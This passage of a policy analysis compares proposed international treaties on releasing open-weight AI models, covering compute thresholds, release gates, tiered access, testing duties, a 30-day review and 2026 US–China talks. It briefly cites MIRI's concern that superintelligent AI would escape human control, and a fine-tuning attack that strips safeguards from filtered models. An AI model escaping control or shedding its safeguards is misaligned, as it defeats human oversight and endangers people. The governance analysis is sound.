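Researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties that would restrict advanced AI far more than European, Chinese or American rules do. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have imposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It drew on the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Most later proposals also focus on the largest training runs, and few deal directly with open weights. The proposals' effects on an open-weight model would range from limits on who may download it to a ban on training it.

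### An agency and a chip agreement on the nuclear pattern

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges most countries to accept those inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an AI counterpart to each. An International AI Agency would spread the benefits of AI and check that countries enforce common safety rules. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that passed those checks could import the most advanced AI chips.

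The rules would cover training runs above 10^26 operations, a threshold that would rise over time. A developer would notify its government before training and, as the rules tightened, also submit a risk assessment. After training, it would face what Belfield calls a "release gate", in which independent testers would examine the model and a regulator would decide whether to authorise deployment. If the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, safeguards or training.

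For an open-weight model, the gate would come at the right moment, while the developer still had the only copy, and it would put the burden of proof on the developer. But the compute limit would miss many important models. Kimi K2's training used about 3% of 10^26 operations. Belfield assumed that training costs would soon exclude everyone but the largest companies, but Moonshot, a start-up, now publishes the strongest open-weight model. Belfield also acknowledged that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly.

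The sanction would also add little pressure on China, because the United States already withholds its best chips, although chip production is concentrated enough to control, with only one to three companies at many steps in the supply chain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a "paucity of orders" for the best chip that China may buy under licence, as Chinese companies try to build their own. Bessent thinks they are many years behind. If he is right, an offer of better chips might persuade China to join, but Washington tightened its restrictions again in November.

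### A halt to large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, and they mainly fear that AI much more capable than people would escape human control and cause human extinction. They say a halt would also reduce misuse.

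The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Runs of those sizes would cost about $1.7 million and $17,000, respectively, at the chip prices assumed earlier for European law. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations and gpt-oss-120b 5 × 10^24. Developers could not train another open model on that scale, but people could keep using the existing ones.

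The compute limits would do little to stop people from altering those existing models. O'Brien and colleagues' 17-hour attack on their filtered models used about 5 × 10^19 operations at the same assumed chip speed, about 0.5% of the amount that would require approval. A separate rule would matter more. It would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-class chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A hospital could still run gpt-oss-120b, which needs one such chip, but it could run Kimi K3, which needs about 20, only in a monitored facility.

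The draft would also restrict research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a developer could train a model to match R1 with 10^24 operations after about 15 months, and with 10^22 after about five and a half years. Without limits on research, the thresholds would have to keep falling until they covered ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such controls, but argue that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

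An executive council, initially China and the United States, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and checks. Penalties would begin with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions and could go as far as disrupting a project. The trigger is compute, so the council would not need evidence that a model was dangerous. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that governments must act before training, because once a dangerous model exists they would also have to control its use, which is much more invasive. That argument is especially strong for open-weight models, because users could run them on machines anywhere.

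However, the proposed halt is far too broad as a response to misuse of open models. Llama 3.1 405B is weak by current standards, yet its training used 38 times the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a halt does not yet exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with strong enforcement. Maria Ressa, now a co-chair of the UN Panel, announced the appeal, and its signatories include Nobel laureates and former heads of state. It leaves governments to choose the limits, but its organisers' examples include help with weapons of mass destruction.

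The effect on open release would depend on a treaty's wording. A ban on using AI to build a biological weapon would add little to existing law, which already bans the weapon, and would place no duty on a developer. A ban on releasing any model that could give substantial help with such a weapon would stop some open releases. Governments would then have to define "substantial help" as a test result, including how testers should retrain the model and how many attempts to allow. Even then, a model that completes a simulated attack once in ten attempts could fall on either side of the treaty's red line by chance.

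### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues address open weights directly. They propose that developers open a model only as far as the evidence on its safety allows, with roughly four levels of access. Safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, would develop the thresholds and tests.

| Level | Who gets what |
|---|---|
| Open | anyone can download the weights |
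| Verified download | approved researchers receive the weights and must keep them secure |
| Sandbox | researchers use the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights |
| Closed | no form of open release is safe enough |

Medical databases such as UK Biobank already work like the second level, giving data only to approved researchers. Weights are harder to protect this way because a single leak makes them public for good. If each institution had a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with ten institutions and about 40% with fifty. The sandbox is therefore the better choice for the most dangerous models.

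Özcan and colleagues argue for common standards but do not propose a treaty or a penalty. Their example compares two models from 2025. Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so the comparison does not show that R1 was equally dangerous.

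| Proposal | Covered models | Assessing body | Trigger | Duty | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | training above 10^26 operations | national regulators and institutes, checked by an international agency | size of the run, then test results | notify before training, wait for authorisation to deploy | no advanced chips |
| Scher and colleagues | training above 10^22 operations | technical body under a US–China council | size of the run | seek approval, or do not train above 10^24 | economic sanctions, then disruption |
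| Red lines call | left to governments | left to governments | crossing an agreed limit | stay within the limit | left to governments |
| Özcan and colleagues | advanced open-weight models | safety institutes and specialists | assessed risk | release only at the suitable level | none |

Belfield's release gate would work well with the tiers. The gate would require a binding decision before release, and the tiers would give the regulator options between full publication and none.

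### What the treaty would cover

A treaty could define its scope by training compute, measured capability, a list of named models or intended use. These definitions suit different duties, because different people have to apply them.

| Basis of scope | Who can apply it | Duty it suits | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | the developer, before training | notice | efficient models and small biological ones |
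| Measured capability | testers who hold the weights | delay or restricted release | abilities the testers miss |
| Named models | companies that host files | refusing or removing a file | altered copies |
| Intended use | police and courts | a ban on helping attackers | has little effect before release |

One treaty could use all four criteria. A developer would have to give notice based on a model's compute, and delay release or restrict access based on its test results. Hugging Face cannot test every upload, so it would need a list of files to check uploads against. Prosecutors would still need a ban based on intent to charge someone who supplied a harmless-looking model to a terrorist group.

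A treaty would also need to cover people who publish modified versions of a model. A sensible rule would apply a developer's duties to anyone who publishes a version that reaches a listed capability level the original did not reach. Someone who only shrinks a harmless model to fit on a phone would not have these duties.

### Duties before release

The least burdensome duty is advance notice, which would require the developer to tell the assessment body the model's size, training compute and planned release date. This duty is also unusually easy to enforce, because publishing weights without notice reveals the breach, whereas a secret training run for a closed model is much harder to detect. Detection would come too late to protect anyone from the model, but the government could still fine the developer, which would give other developers a reason to comply.

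A duty to test would have to include worst-case fine-tuning. The developer or an accredited institute could do the testing, but the institute would need the weights, or supervised access to them, to check the result.

The duty to exclude hazardous training data is the hardest to check. Suppose inspectors read 10,000 randomly chosen documents from a collection of a billion and find nothing hazardous. They could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.03% of the documents, or 300,000, are hazardous. It would be better to run an agreed filter over the whole collection on the developer's premises and then test what the model had learned. The developer would have to know the rule before training, so notice just before release would be too late for this duty.

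### Duties after release

A treaty could require hosting companies to refuse or remove listed files, using digital fingerprints to find exact copies. Hosts could also ask uploaders which model they started from, and hold back altered versions of a listed one. Hosts already do some screening. Özcan and colleagues describe a security tool, connected to Hugging Face, that has helped find technical vulnerabilities in thousands of open models. It scans for faults such as hidden malicious code, not for dangerous knowledge, so the assessment body would still have to supply the list. These duties would make a model harder to find, but people could still share it through file-sharing networks.

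Incident reporting also needs to work differently for open-weight models. Victims, security companies and cloud providers are more likely than the developer to have the evidence, and they may be unable to tell which model the attacker used. Governments should therefore have the duty to collect incident reports and pass on the serious ones, stating how confident they are about which model was used.

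### A 30-day review: an illustration

Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous level of hacking ability on 1 January, and an open-weight developer matches it on 1 May and is ready to publish the weights that day. A treaty requiring a 30-day review would delay publication to 31 May. The dates are invented, but the four-month lag is the low end of the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 range of four to seven months.

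| | 4-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' lead without a review | 120 days | 212 days |
| Review as a share of the lag | about a quarter | about a seventh |
| Defenders' lead with a review | 150 days | 242 days |

Defenders would have about one extra month before each new level of ability became public. This extra time would not build up from one release to the next, because developers would keep training during each review.

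The month would be most useful for repairing software. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 with the help of advanced models. At that pace, it could fix about 400 more in another month, before attackers had an equivalent tool without safeguards. The real gain would be smaller because users take time to install updates, and it would depend on defenders having access to the closed model or at least its findings. A month alone would do little against biological attacks, because new laws on DNA orders and new laboratory capacity take much longer. The review would help against those attacks mainly if it led to a decision to restrict the model.

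The developer would lose part of a model's short product life. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3, so a 30-day hold would take up almost a third of a model's time as the company's newest. If the review had begun when Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro through an interface, it would have delayed the weights by only about 18 days, and the company could have kept selling access throughout.

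Users who could use that interface would lose little. But a hospital that had to keep its records on its own premises would be left with an older model for another month. The review would also delay some defenders, because security teams that wanted to run the new model themselves would have to wait just as long.

The review should end automatically on day 30 unless the assessment body has found a danger, so that slow or hostile officials cannot block a release by doing nothing. Developers could release a model within days if it passed the early tests.

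### Objections to binding rules

The most obvious objection is that nobody can recall copies of a model after its release. This is a good reason to put the main duties before release and aim them at levels of ability that no open model has yet reached, though those levels are rising quickly.

A developer in a country outside the treaty could still publish any model, but few such developers are currently near the frontier. All the open-weight models in Amazon's December comparison came from China, the United States or France, so a treaty that included China, the United States and the European Union would cover them all. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, while the next competitor after both would probably need a couple of years. Members could use that time to persuade other countries to join. The Montreal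 Protocol, which restricts trade in controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined, is a precedent. A member that broke the rules would be a more serious problem than a non-member far behind the frontier, because it could publish a leading model immediately.

Rules might also entrench companies with closed models. Each month's delay to open models would extend their closed competitors' lead by a month, and a $2 million test would burden a university much more than OpenAI. The assessment body could pay for the tests with a levy based on revenue. Closed models at the same level should face equivalent tests, and their developers should have to protect the weights and give defenders early access. Closed companies would still keep some of the advantage, and governments should count that as a drawback of the treaty.

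Poorer countries have reason to worry about losing access to AI models. Özcan and colleagues accept that a careful policy may eventually leave most of the world without some models. Many uses, such as diagnosing crop disease on a phone, need only small models that no sensible threshold would cover. The treaty could fund regional computing centres where local researchers and hospitals could use restricted models in a sandbox. But a country that depends on somebody else's computers can lose access in a political dispute, much as foreign users lost two Anthropic models in June 2026. The centres would need a legal guarantee that no single government could cut them off.

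Finally, publishing a finding could show attackers which model to choose. Reaching findings before release would reduce that danger. The body could also send hosting companies model fingerprints without explaining why. Attackers can also learn much from developers' announcements, such as the score Moonshot announced for K3.1 Pro on exploiting software flaws.

### The dialogue between China and the United States

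The only official talks that bear directly on these choices are between the United States and China, the two countries whose developers matter most. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House used nearly the same words but promised the exchange "by November" and called the technology "super intelligence". Neither text mentions open weights, tests or binding duties.

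On 10 November Bessent gave a fuller account of American aims, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the closest either government came to discussing a release treaty. The same report says Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails, for fear of weakening America's lead. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

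The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention that pledge but records Xi's call for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails, but neither of the other accounts confirms it. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, adds that disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained.

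None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel. The November meetings produced a shared statement of concern and, according to the American account, a military pledge, but no known commitment on releasing models. Bessent also called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said they were being used in cyberattacks, which suggests that Washington still sees open Chinese models largely as a rival's product.

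Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the approach to open models among the issues the two countries need to address in their AI talks, along with who attends. At an earlier meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. A discussion of test methods would need specialists on both sides. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system.

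The incident channel could be a modest first step. An alert about an open-weight model already in use would help the other country defend itself, but the weights could not be recalled. If the two governments also used the channel to give notice of major open releases, each could ask for tests before the weights became public. They could start with 30 days' voluntary notice, without agreeing on what counts as dangerous or giving any outside body power over their companies. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
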